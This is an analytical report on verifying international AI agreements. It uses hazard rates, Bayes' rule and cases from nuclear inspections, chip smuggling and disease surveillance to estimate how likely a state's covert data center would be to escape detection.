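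Accounts differ on what the United States gave North Korea in exchange for access. GAO's *U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000) describes a new project with 100,000 tons of American food, along with seed potatoes from a group of charities. The secretary of state denied that this was compensation, but US officials said that North Korea saw it partly that way. Niksch says the United States gave 500,000 tons or more in exchange for access. Total American food aid was 500,000 tons in 1998 and had reached 600,000 for 1999 by May, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. The increase fits GAO's figure, although nobody knows how much aid the United States would have given without the dispute.

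Even after the visit, skeptics argued that North Korea had removed equipment beforehand, because satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site. The bare rock makes it unlikely that a working plant had been removed, and the State Department said that construction had not reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would arrive. But the visit provided little evidence about the rest of the country. Press reports said that US intelligence was watching at least ten other suspicious installations, and in March 2000 President Clinton told Congress he could not certify that North Korea was not acquiring enriched uranium. If each site required nine months of dispute and negotiation, ten more visits would have taken years unless they ran in parallel.

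### Why inspectors rarely demand a visit

Treaties can give inspectors a right to visit suspicious sites without bargaining for each one. Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection if routine ones don't give it enough information. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed any member to demand a challenge inspection of another. The IAEA has very rarely asked for a special inspection, and apparently no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection.

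The best-known demand for a special inspection shows that an accusation can have serious consequences even when the evidence is good. By late 1992, the IAEA had evidence that North Korea had extracted more plutonium than the 80 grams it had disclosed. In February 1993, according to Niksch, the agency demanded access to two apparent waste sites at Yongbyon. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later suspended its withdrawal, but the 1994 deal postponed the question of the two sites for at least five years.

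Fear of making a false accusation may not be the main reason these inspections are rare. States may settle most suspicions privately, have few serious ones, or want to avoid revealing how their intelligence agencies learned of a site. The threat of an inspection may also deter some violations. But a government that expects a crisis whenever it demands a visit will probably wait for very strong evidence, which has the same effect as a high alarm threshold. In the earlier example with three signs of a data center, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of a hidden facility to 3.5% with a 50% threshold, but only to 6.1% with a 90% threshold.

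Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight AI proposals, six of which include challenge inspections, although they class these inspections as a way to check monitored facilities. If states used them as rarely as they have under the chemical weapons treaty, they would clear very few false alarms. An agreement could instead give inspectors a fixed number of visits each year that need no stated reason, so that asking for one would not be an accusation. Ten such visits would clear the ten buildings left after two checks in the example with a million candidates.

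## How does the chance of detection build up over the life of a covert project?

The estimates so far mostly describe a single search. A covert data center takes years to plan, build and use, and someone may come across it at any point. An inspectorate that watches a country for three years and finds nothing learns more than one that looks once. How much more depends on which stages of a project those three years would have covered.

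### Hazard rates

Statisticians describe this kind of risk with a hazard rate, which here is the probability per unit of time that someone discovers a project that is still hidden. If the rate is h and the project lasts for a time t, it stays hidden with probability exp(−ht). The derivation is the same as for random search, with time under surveillance in place of coverage. If the project has several stages, with a rate of hᵢ during a stage of length tᵢ, the survival probabilities multiply and the exponents add:

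probability of staying hidden = exp(−Σ hᵢtᵢ)

The detection probability d is 1 minus this.

Suppose the state in the running case spends 12 months acquiring chips, 12 months building the site, connecting it to power and hiring staff, and 12 months operating it. For illustration, let the hazard rates in these phases be 2%, 5% and 3% a month. The cumulative hazard is then 0.24 + 0.60 + 0.36 = 1.20, which gives a 70% chance of detection over the three years. If surveillance begins only when the data center starts operating, the chance is 30%. Finding nothing in three years of surveillance lowers the probability of a hidden facility from 10% to 3.2%, while finding nothing in the final year alone lowers it only to 7.2%.

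The length of a stage matters as much as its detection rate. If construction takes 24 months instead of 12, the detection probability rises from 70% to 83%. If the state instead halves the length of every stage, the probability falls from 70% to 45%, although a rushed project would probably attract more attention each month.

Analysts usually don't know how old a hidden project would be. Suppose they have watched the country throughout, and a project, if there is one, is equally likely to have just acquired its chips, just finished construction or just completed its year of operation. The chance that it has escaped notice is 79%, 43% or 30% respectively, which averages 51%. A null result therefore lowers the probability in the running case to 5.3%, compared with 3.2% if any project would have completed its year of operation. Newer projects are more likely to have been missed, so if one has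 escaped notice, there is a 52% chance that it has only just acquired its chips.

The formula also treats every month as a new chance of discovery. If the same blind spot lasts for the whole project, the true detection probability is lower than the formula gives.

### What each stage can reveal

| Stage | Evidence it can produce | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring chips | Missing stock, suspicious orders, arrests | Chip makers, customs officers, police, resellers |
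| Construction | Satellite images, permits, equipment orders | Image analysts, contractors, suppliers |
| Power connection | New lines, substations or generators | Utilities, equipment makers, image analysts |
| Staffing | Recruitment, leaks, defections | Employees and people they know |
| Operation | Heat, constant power use, repairs | Image analysts, utilities, maintenance firms |

Chip smuggling has left the most public evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100 chips. It also reports that Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million. Epoch AI documented the smuggling of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents to China, about 45% of its median estimate of 660,000 for the total.

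That 45% is not the chance of detecting a data center. A site of 100,000 H100s would need about 42 orders of 2,400 chips. If each order had an independent 5% chance of being discovered, investigators would have an 88% chance of discovering at least one. But an investigator who catches a reseller may learn only that chips are missing, not where they went. The 2% a month in the example is the chance of discovering the project itself, which should be much lower than the chance of discovering some smuggling.

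Construction can reveal a data center's location to investigators. Permits and company publications are not enough on their own, so FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check that future AI agreements could use. But an image of a building does not establish how much computing it will hold. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that a site's actual cooling capacity may be as little as half or as much as twice what its model estimates from the equipment. A site estimated to have 100 megawatts of cooling could therefore have anywhere from 50 to 200, so analysts could find a building early without knowing whether it is above the agreement's threshold.

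A state could also spread the computing over several sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret under the international agreement MIRI proposes to halt advanced AI development. The agreement would allow inspections of random sites as well as suspicious ones, and evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the rest of the network.

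In the hazard model, this conclusion depends on the links between sites. Suppose ten small sites each have a hazard rate of 1% a month. If the discovery of one exposes all ten, the network's rate is 10% a month, and the whole network has a 70% chance of being discovered within a year. If each site reveals nothing about the others, inspectors would still have a 70% chance of catching a violation in that year, but they would find only 11% of the computing power on average.

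### Finding a project in time

A government can discover a project and still be too late to stop it, because it first has to confirm the evidence, confront the other state and decide what to do. At Kumchang-ri, nine months passed between the first press reports and the inspection.

Suppose a response takes nine months, and the project in the example achieves its purpose at the end of its third year. Discovery then helps only if it comes by month 27.

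| Surveillance begins with | Detected by month 36 | Detected by month 27 | Posterior probability after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip acquisition | 70% | 61% | 3.2% |
| Construction | 62% | 50% | 4.1% |
| Operation | 30% | 9% | 7.2% |

*Illustrative figures for the running case: prior probability 10%, no unresolved false alarms.*

Most discoveries would come in time for a response if surveillance began at the start of the project, but fewer than a third would if it began only when the data center started operating. If the data center needed to operate for only six months to achieve its purpose, surveillance that began with operation could never lead to a response in time.

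Under Bayes' rule, the update from a null result depends on the probability that a project would have been detected by that date, even if the discovery would have come too late to be useful. A government that wants to know whether an agreement protects it needs the probability of detection early enough to act. An inspectorate should report both, because a high probability of late detection can make a null result convincing without making anyone safer.

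The response may take much longer than nine months if governments disagree about the evidence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, in which radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other can detect it too. The essay argues that an AI violation would have no comparably clear sign, so governments would be in a position like learning of a launch from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. It also objects that the agreement it criticizes has no procedure for settling disputes before the two sides start destroying each other's chips. In a reply below the essay, one of the plan's authors concedes that governments would have to muddle through case by case, but argues that they would still be better off than with no deal.

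### The covert-project model for AI 2040

The essay criticizes an agreement from AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group was still revising the scenario's supplements in late September, according to a column by the Japanese company Timewell, so the scenario's figures may change.

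One supplement models a Chinese covert project and estimates that China could secretly acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A comment on *Plan A* quotes this estimate. The model assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China runs the diversion competently.

These figures do not include the chance of detection after the diversion, and they exclude only diversions that would give the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. If the United States learned that many chips were missing but could not prove that China had diverted them, the model would count the diversion as a success. An analyst using Bayes' rule should still raise the probability of a hidden facility because of the missing chips.

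In the branch of the scenario where China runs such a project, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has roughly 200 million at the start of 2029. The facility in the running example would have 0.05% of that total, half the low end of the model's range. If the model is right, a state could probably acquire the chips for such a facility without being detected at the time, and most of the detection probability would have to come from later stages. Without the first stage, the detection probability in the example is 62%.

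For the project's later life, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the scenario's estimate that the covert project has less than a 10% chance of victory, because it must both stay undetected and progress fast enough. This number can't be used in Bayes' rule because it combines two probabilities. A 90% chance of staying hidden and a 10% chance of then progressing fast enough would give a 9% chance of victory, but so would a 10% chance of staying hidden and a 90% chance of then progressing fast enough. The probability of detection is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second.

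*Plan A* estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, six times slower, with an 80% confidence range of 3.5 to 8 times. A smaller project would therefore have to stay hidden for longer. Suppose a large project needs 12 months of operation at a hazard rate of 3% a month, which gives a 30% chance of discovery in that stage. At the same hazard rate, a project with a tenth of the computing power would need 72 months and have an 88% chance of discovery. Even if its smaller size halved the hazard rate, the chance would be 66%.

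The group also hopes for better detection methods. Its supplement includes what it calls "AI silver bullet" technologies, in particular lie detectors and ways of auditing AI systems without violating privacy. By 2040 in the scenario, such technologies have made people very confident that no covert project exists. In the hazard model, a new method like this can expose a project of any age. If it had an 80% chance of doing so, the example project would have only a 6% chance of remaining hidden afterward, and a null result would lower the probability in the running case to 0.7%. But these technologies do not yet work well enough, and by the time they do, the project may have achieved its purpose.

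Readers have disputed the model from both sides. One commenter on the scenario's announcement doubts that either power would attempt a covert project, and puts the chance that espionage would uncover one at more than 70% if governments had also dismantled the chip industry. The commenter adds that chips probably wear out after about five years, so a long project would have to buy new ones and face the risks of the acquisition stage again. The 70% figure is an intuition, but if chips do fail that fast, the need to replace them is a reason to expect the hazard rate to rise in an old project.

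Another commenter in that debate fears that researchers will discover a far more efficient learning algorithm. A dangerous project could then be small and fast, which would lower its hazard rate and shorten the time it had to stay hidden. The scenario includes measures to slow such discoveries, but it also requires AI research to be public, so a covert project could use whatever others publish.

A reader of the group's blog objects that China might gain from cheating even if its project failed, because the deal would still have slowed the United States. A low chance of success may therefore not deter the attempt. This affects the prior probability that a covert project exists, but not the probability of detecting one.

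### How long nuclear sites stayed hidden

Secret nuclear sites provide some actual times to exposure.

| Site | Work began | Public exposure | Years | Who exposed it | Operating by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | August 2002 | 2 | An exiled Iranian opposition group | No |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006, after earlier work from 2002 to 2004 | September 2009 | 3 | The United States, Britain and France | No |
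| Reactor at al-Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israel, which bombed it | No |
| Yongbyon enrichment plant, North Korea | 2009 | November 2010 | 1.5 | North Korea, which showed it to American visitors | Yes, according to North Korea |
| Kangson, North Korea, a suspected enrichment plant | About 2002 | 2018 | 16 | American researchers and journalists | Probably |

*Dates and durations are approximate. For Fordow, the duration counts from 2006.*

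Public exposure can come long after detection. US intelligence had watched Fordow for years before President Obama announced its existence. Iran told the IAEA about the site a few days before the announcement, apparently because it knew that others had found it. American agencies also reportedly knew of Kangson well before 2018. The times in the table are therefore upper limits on how long the sites stayed hidden from all foreign governments.

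American analysts had seen the building at al-Kibar in satellite images but could not identify it until Israel supplied photographs from inside in 2007. The building had been visible for years, so the hazard rate depended much more on whether analysts could recognize it than on how many images they had.

The measured time to detection also depends heavily on the starting point. Natanz was exposed about two years after construction began, but about 17 years after Iran started its secret enrichment work in 1985. North Korea's enrichment effort dates from the 1990s, and the United States confronted the country about it in October 2002, eight years before the visitors saw the plant at Yongbyon. Inspectors who regularly visited Iraq's declared sites also missed its program before 1991. A large building may be easier to discover than the research and purchases that precede it.

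These cases can give a rough hazard rate. If the rate is constant, the standard estimate is the number of discoveries divided by the combined time that all sites stayed hidden, including any still undiscovered. Natanz, Fordow, al-Kibar and Yongbyon stayed hidden for a combined 12.5 years. Outsiders discovered three of them, and North Korea revealed the fourth itself, so the estimate is 3/12.5, or 24% a year (2% a month). At that rate, the probability of detection over three years would be 51%.

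Including Kangson changes the estimate to 4/28.5, or 14% a year, and the three-year detection probability to 34%. If one more site has been secret for 20 years, the estimate falls to 4/48.5, or 8% a year, and the detection probability to 22%. In the running case, three years without a detection would lower the probability of a hidden facility to 5.1% if analysts count neither site, 6.8% if they count Kangson, and 8.0% if they count both.

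Any detection rate based only on exposed sites is therefore probably too high. With so few cases, a single site can change the estimate by almost half. The sites were also all in countries that foreign intelligence agencies watched unusually closely, so the rates may not apply to a state that nobody suspects.

### How fast people leak

Every employee who knows about a project adds to its hazard rate. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure this effect in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), to show that thousands of people could not have kept secrets such as a faked Moon landing. If each of N people has a probability p of exposing the secret in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes used this as the yearly hazard rate, so the probability of exposure within t years is

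1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

He estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's surveillance program, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated. His lowest estimate was about 4 in a million per person per year. At that rate, a faked Moon landing involving 411,000 people would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

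Critics object that a rate taken only from exposed secrets leaves out the secrets that people kept, as the nuclear record also does. This omission makes the estimate too high. But the 30,000 people counted for the surveillance program are roughly the agency's whole staff. Far fewer would have known enough to expose it, which makes the estimate per person too low. Nobody knows which error is larger. The original paper also made a mathematical mistake that allowed its total probability of exposure to fall over time as conspirators died, which is impossible. The journal later published a correction.

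The leak rates from the three cases also differ widely. The FBI case, with about 500 people and six years of secrecy, gives a rate about 60 times that of the surveillance program. Suppose 500 people know about the data center in the running case for five years. At the low rate, the chance of a leak is 1%, and the absence of one lowers the probability that the facility exists from 10% only to 9.9%. At the high rate, the chance of a leak is 44%, and the absence of one lowers the probability to 5.9%.

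Britain's wartime codebreaking center at Bletchley Park suggests that the low rate is more accurate for disciplined staff. About 10,000 people worked there, and the public learned what they had done only in the 1970s, nearly 30 years after the war. They would have had about a 30% chance of keeping the secret that long at the low rate, and practically none at the high rate. Yet John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union during the war. Under an AI agreement, a leak to another government or to the inspectors would be enough to expose a covert project, and Grimes's estimate does not measure how often such leaks happen.

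## Why does each further clean inspection add less assurance?

Each further clean inspection usually adds less assurance than the one before. This may be because little doubt remains, the method is unable to detect some facilities, its detection probability is unknown, or the state could start a new project after the inspectors leave.

To compare these effects, suppose inspectors in the running case search the whole country once a year, and each search has a 50% chance of finding a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents if one exists. The table shows the probability of a hidden facility after a series of clean inspections.

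| Clean inspections | Independent inspections | 20% of facilities invisible to the method | Detection probability unknown | 2% chance a year of a new project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 9 | 0.02% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

*Illustrative figures for the running case: prior probability 10%, no unresolved false alarms. In the third column, the 50% applies to the 80% of facilities that the method can see. In the fourth, every detection probability from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start.*

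### Little doubt left to remove

If inspections are independent, their miss probabilities multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − d)^n

With a detection probability of 50%, each clean inspection halves the odds that a hidden data center exists, from 1:9 to 1:18, then 1:36 and 1:72. The probability starts at 10% and falls by 4.7 percentage points after the first inspection, 2.6 after the second and 1.3 after the third. The third inspection is as strong evidence as the first, but it lowers the probability less because the probability was already down to 2.7%.

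For a government that starts out suspicious, each clean inspection at first lowers the probability by more than the one before, and later by less. From a prior probability of 90%, the same inspections lower it to 82%, 69%, 53%, 36% and 22%. The fourth inspection brings the largest fall, about 17 points.

At some point another inspection costs more than it is worth. Planners of livestock disease surveillance can find that point by adding the cost of surveillance to the expected cost of error, which is the probability of missing an infection multiplied by the harm it would do, and looking for the lowest total (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*).

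In the running example, the probability that a facility exists and escapes detection is 10% with no inspections, 5% with one, 2.5% with two and 1.25% with three. Suppose an undetected facility would do 100 times as much harm as an inspection costs, and finding it would prevent that harm. The first inspection then prevents expected harm worth five times its cost and the third 1.25 times, but the fourth prevents only about 0.6 times, so the inspectorate should stop after three. If the harm were 1,000 times the cost, it should stop after six, so a tenfold increase in harm justifies only three more inspections, provided the inspections are independent.

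### Facilities the method cannot see

Inspections that share a weakness are not independent, so each further clean one adds less assurance. In a common-cause miss, every repetition of a search method fails for the same reason. Dead beacons caused such a miss in the Air France search, and a good disguise could cause one in a search for a hidden data center.

Let u be the share of possible facilities that the method can never find. The miss probability after n inspections is then

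β = u + (1 − u)(1 − d)^n

The second term covers facilities that the inspectors could have found but missed n times. It shrinks toward zero as n grows, while the first term stays the same. With u at 20% and d at 50%, the miss probability is 60% after one inspection, 40% after two and 22.5% after five. The probability that a hidden facility exists falls to 6.3%, 4.3% and 2.4% respectively, and it stays above 2.2% however many clean inspections follow.

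Each clean inspection also makes it more likely that a facility, if there is one, is of the invisible kind. That chance rises from 20% to 33% after one clean inspection and to 89% after five. The first inspection had a 40% chance of finding an existing facility, but an equally thorough sixth inspection has less than a 6% chance.

A better sensor hardly helps at this stage. If d were 90% instead of 50%, five clean inspections would leave a 2.2% probability that a hidden data center exists, instead of 2.4%. Keeping d at 50% but halving the invisible share to 10% would lower that probability to 1.4%.

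If inspectors search for each test site only once, the trial can fail to reveal that some sites are undetectable. They would find about 40% of a varied set of sites. An analyst who then assumed an independent 40% chance of detection at every inspection would calculate that five clean results lower the probability of a hidden data center to 0.9%, when the correct figure is 2.4%. Searching for the same sites again would reveal the mistake, because inspectors would miss the undetectable ones every time.

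The same formula applies to a problem in cryptography. Many encryption systems need large prime numbers, and each run of the Rabin-Miller test rejects a non-prime number at least three times out of four. Repeating the test 64 times should reduce the chance of a wrong answer to 1 in 2^128. But Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, point out that a cosmic ray can flip one bit of the program and make it accept non-prime numbers. They estimate the probability of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion for a program that has spent a month in memory, which is more than 2^80 times the intended error. By their figures, hardware becomes the main source of error after about 21 repetitions, so the other 43 add almost no assurance.

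Health workers searching for polio in Nigeria repeatedly missed it for the same reason. The country reported no wild poliovirus for two years after July 2014. In October 2015, *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* estimated a 91% probability that the virus was gone from Kano state, rising to 99% if another year passed without cases. Two cases appeared in another state, Borno, in August 2016, and two more followed in September. *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa et al., 2017) reported that genetic differences showed the virus had been spreading undetected for a long time.

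*Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations* explains that civil unrest kept the polio program from vaccinating or looking for cases in parts of Borno for several years. Staff knew about this gap, but *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas* reports that many of them believed the people there were too few and too scattered to keep the virus going. In effect, they had set u close to zero. The Kano model may have been right about Kano, but its figure was presented as an upper limit for all of Africa. Clean months in the rest of Nigeria, however many, were no evidence about areas where nobody was looking.

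Weak surveillance could also have caused the long gap in detections, even without a blind spot. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* estimates that between 2014 and 2016, tests of paralyzed patients and environmental samples together had a 5% to 9% chance per month of detecting infection in Nigeria. Even if each month's chance of detection had been independent, surveillance would have had a 10% to 29% chance of missing the virus for 24 months in a row.

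### A detection probability that nobody has measured

Analysts may have no good reason to assume that the detection probability d is 50% or any other particular value. If they consider every value from 0% to 100% equally likely, the probability that n inspections all miss a hidden data center that exists is the average of (1 − d)^n over that range, which is 1/(n + 1).

With one inspection, the probability of missing a hidden facility is 50%, the same as if d were known to be 50%. With nine, the probability that all of them miss it is 1 in 10, so nine clean inspections lower the probability that a hidden facility exists to 1.1%. If d were known to be 50%, they would lower it to 0.02%.

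Each further clean inspection adds less assurance because, luck aside, there may be no facility or the method may be poor. If a facility exists and nine inspections have missed it, the method is probably weak, and the chance that the tenth will find it is only 1 in 11. In general, the chance of success after n misses is 1/(n + 2). *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) notes that simple induction assigns this same probability to an uncommon event after n common ones.

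When d is unknown, the probability keeps falling with each clean inspection, though very slowly, whereas a common-cause miss sets a minimum it can't fall below. Almost all of the remaining probability comes from the possibility that d is very low. If the analysts could establish just that d lies between 30% and 70%, nine clean inspections would lower the probability to 0.08% instead of 1.1%.

The same effect appears in a continuous search. Kishi and Tatsuno (1981), in *Adaptive Search and Stop with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, trace the interest in uncertain sensors to the hunt for the Scorpion. They adapt the random-search formula by letting the sensor's rate of detection follow a gamma distribution, a curve that allows any positive value. The miss probability becomes

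β = (1 + z/λ)^(−λ)

where z is the expected coverage and λ measures how well the searchers know their sensor. The standard deviation of the rate is its average divided by √λ. As λ grows, the formula approaches the familiar exp(−z).

If λ is 2, the standard deviation is 71% of the average. Lowering the probability in the running case from 10% to 1% then takes a coverage of 4.6, compared with 2.4 for a well-understood sensor. Lowering it to 0.1% takes a coverage of 19, compared with 4.7. The extra coverage needed because d is unknown therefore rises steeply with the assurance a government wants.

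### Projects that start after the inspectors leave

Let r be the probability that a state without a hidden facility acquires one between two inspections. If the odds were o after the last inspection, they have risen to (o + r)/(1 − r) just before the next. That inspection, if it is clean, multiplies them by its miss probability β. Over time the rise and the fall come to balance, and the odds after each inspection settle at

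βr / (1 − r − β)

With β at 50% and r at 2%, the probability eventually falls to 2.0% just after each inspection and climbs back to 4.0% just before the next. The higher value is r/d. Even perfect inspections can't bring that value below r, because a project may have started since the last one.

An inspectorate can lower both values by searching more often or by making new projects less likely. Inspecting twice a year instead of once would lower them to 1.0% and 2.0%. Keeping the same inspections but cutting r to 0.2%, for instance by tracking new chips more closely, would lower them to 0.2% and 0.4%. In this example, work on the chip supply could add far more assurance than further searches.

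The probability can also rise toward its settled value. For a trusted state, a 1% probability of a hidden data center falls to 0.5% after the first clean inspection, then climbs toward 2.0% even though every later inspection is clean. Ausvet's *Confidence of population freedom for multiple time periods*, an online calculator for disease surveillance, therefore describes the settled value as either a maximum or a minimum.

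Blind spots make this worse. Suppose the method cannot detect 20% of facilities, whether old or new. Inspections can never rule these out, so the probability that one exists grows with each year in which one could be built. In the running case, the probability of a hidden facility falls to 5.2% after three annual inspections, then rises to 7.7% after ten and 12.5% after twenty, which is higher than before the first inspection. A government that counted only the clean reports would wrongly think the risk was at its lowest after twenty years. The calculation overstates the risk over long periods because it assumes that hidden projects never close and that no other evidence arrives.

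### How veterinarians show that a disease is absent

Countries that export livestock often have to show that their herds are free of a disease, even though they can't test every animal. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced what is now the reference method for doing this. The method accounts for both repeated clean results and new introductions of the disease.

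The analysts first choose a design prevalence, the level of infection that surveillance must be able to detect. They then draw a scenario tree, which divides the animals into groups with different risks and follows each group through the steps that lead to a detection. The chance that one source of data reveals the disease is

1 − (1 − p* × Se)^n

where p* is the design prevalence, Se is the chance of detecting an infected animal that comes through surveillance, and n is the number of animals. Testing 300 cattle with a 90% sensitive test would have a 93% chance of revealing a disease that infected 1% of them. For hidden data centers, the equivalent of the design prevalence would be one facility of a stated size.

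Next, the analysts combine the sources, allowing for any overlap between them. *Combining information from surveys of several species* extended the method to as many as five animal populations to estimate whether Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a parasite. Finally, the analysts apply Bayes' rule period by period. The result for one period becomes the prior for the next, after a deduction for the risk that the disease has arrived in the meantime. The method assumes that someone investigates every positive test until it proves true or false. The running case makes the same assumption about false alarms.

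Australia's polio surveillance shows how assurance levels off. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance for poliovirus* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) estimated that the surveillance had an 8.2% chance per month of detecting the virus if about 200 people were infected. The country had recorded one imported case in 30 years, so the paper set the monthly risk of introduction at about 1 in 360. It started from a 50% probability that Australia was free of polio.

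| Years without a detection | Free of polio, surveillance as it was | Free of polio, WHO standards met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.2% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 97.8% | 99.4% |

*Median estimates by Watkins and colleagues for an infection of 1 in 100,000 people, with equal risk at every age.*

The second decade of clean surveillance added no assurance. Meeting the World Health Organization's standards would have raised the monthly chance of detection to 23.8% and increased the highest probability of freedom from infection that clean results could support, mainly because doctors would have sent in proper samples for 80% of paralyzed children instead of 29%. The number of infected people that surveillance had to detect mattered even more. If that number was only about 20, five years of clean results raised the probability of freedom from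 infection only from 50% to 56.5%.

An inspectorate can also set its budget by choosing the confidence it wants and solving the formula for the chance of detection it needs. In an example from RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, the yearly risk of introduction is 10%, so surveillance needs at least a 69% chance of detection each year to sustain 95% confidence of absence.

These calculations depend on two inputs that are very difficult to check. Meletis and colleagues consider the probability of introduction almost impossible to estimate from data, because there are too few similar cases. Experts may also have to guess the sensitivity, and a single missed outbreak would not prove them wrong, since any sensitivity below 100% allows for one. Analysts of hidden data centers would have the same trouble with r and d. Allowing for overlap between sources protects against common-cause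 misses only if someone has already thought of the common cause.

### Results that are too good to be true

So far, further clean results have added little or nothing, but Gunn and colleagues show that further agreement can even lower confidence in a conclusion. In their main example, witnesses try to pick a criminal out of a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments, Gunn and colleagues assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

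If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94%, when three witnesses all identify the suspect. Ten witnesses in a row would rarely identify even a guilty suspect in a fair line-up, so their agreement suggests that the line-up was biased, and the probability of guilt falls to 59%. Gunn and colleagues see the same reasoning in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all the judges found him guilty of a capital crime.

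*Too good to be true* does not directly address null results, and in the four models of the running case a clean inspection never by itself raises the probability of a hidden data center, because in those models an innocent state produces a clean result every time. Perfect agreement can become suspicious only if an honest search would sometimes produce a different result.

Real searches raise false alarms. Suppose each inspection has a 30% chance of raising a false alarm, which the inspectors then resolve, and separately a 50% chance of finding a facility if one exists. The whole inspection system may also have failed, for instance because the state controls what the inspectors see, in which case it never raises any alarm. Suppose the chance of such a failure is 20% if the state is hiding a facility and 1% if it is not.

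| Inspections without a single alarm | Probability of a hidden facility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 11.4% |
| 10 | 36.9% |

*Illustrative figures for the running case.*

Two inspections without any alarm, even a false one, are reassuring, but ten are worrying because a working system in an innocent state would stay silent that long less than 3% of the time. If the inspectors had raised and resolved one false alarm, they would know that the system worked, and ten inspections that found nothing would leave less than a 0.01% probability that a hidden data center exists. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that a guilty state is much more likely than an innocent one to have corrupted the inspections. If the inspections were equally likely to fail in both cases, a long silence would only return the probability to 10%. Inspectors should therefore report the alarms they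 resolved along with the final result.

*A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about agreement. If many witnesses report a common event and one reports an uncommon one, the probability of the uncommon event approaches 50% as the number of witnesses grows. Unreliable witnesses would probably have contradicted each other, so the majority's agreement suggests that all the witnesses are reliable, including the dissenter. The two results differ because random errors make witnesses disagree, whereas a biased line-up makes them all wrong in the same way. A method that cannot detect a facility also fails in the same way every time, so a run of clean inspections is no evidence that the method works.

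### Methods that fail for different reasons

Inspectors can reduce common-cause misses by adding a method with a different weakness. Suppose each of two methods can never detect 20% of facilities and has a 50% chance per inspection of finding any other facility. If their blind spots are independent, only 4% of facilities are undetectable by both. Five clean inspections with each method then lower the probability in the running case to 0.6%, compared with 2.2% after ten inspections with one method. The floor, which is the lowest probability that more clean inspections could reach, drops from 2.2% with one method to 0.4% with both. If half the facilities that one method can't detect are also undetectable by the other, the floor with both is 1.1%.

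Baker and colleagues apply this idea to AI agreements as a whole, proposing six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. Satellite images only supplement these layers.

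Whistleblower programs and interviews can help reveal a hidden site because an employee may know what is inside a building that looks like a warehouse from above. But the two methods are not fully independent. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well those people can lie. A small, loyal staff could defeat both, so an analyst should not multiply the probabilities that each would miss a site as if they were independent.

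Fixing the shared weakness can also be easier than adding a new method. In the prime-number example, Gunn and colleagues recommend error-correcting memory, which removes most of the risk that repeating the test cannot reduce. The equivalent in Nigeria was to get surveillance into the areas that insurgents had closed off.

### Random choice of sites

Inspectors can also create a blind spot by returning to the same sites. Suppose they can visit half of the candidate sites each year, and a visit always reveals a facility if one is there. If they visit the same half every year, the first clean round lowers the probability in the running case to 5.3% and later rounds add nothing. The probability falls to 1.4% after three clean rounds if they instead pick a new half at random each year, because each round's chance of missing the facility is then independent of the others.

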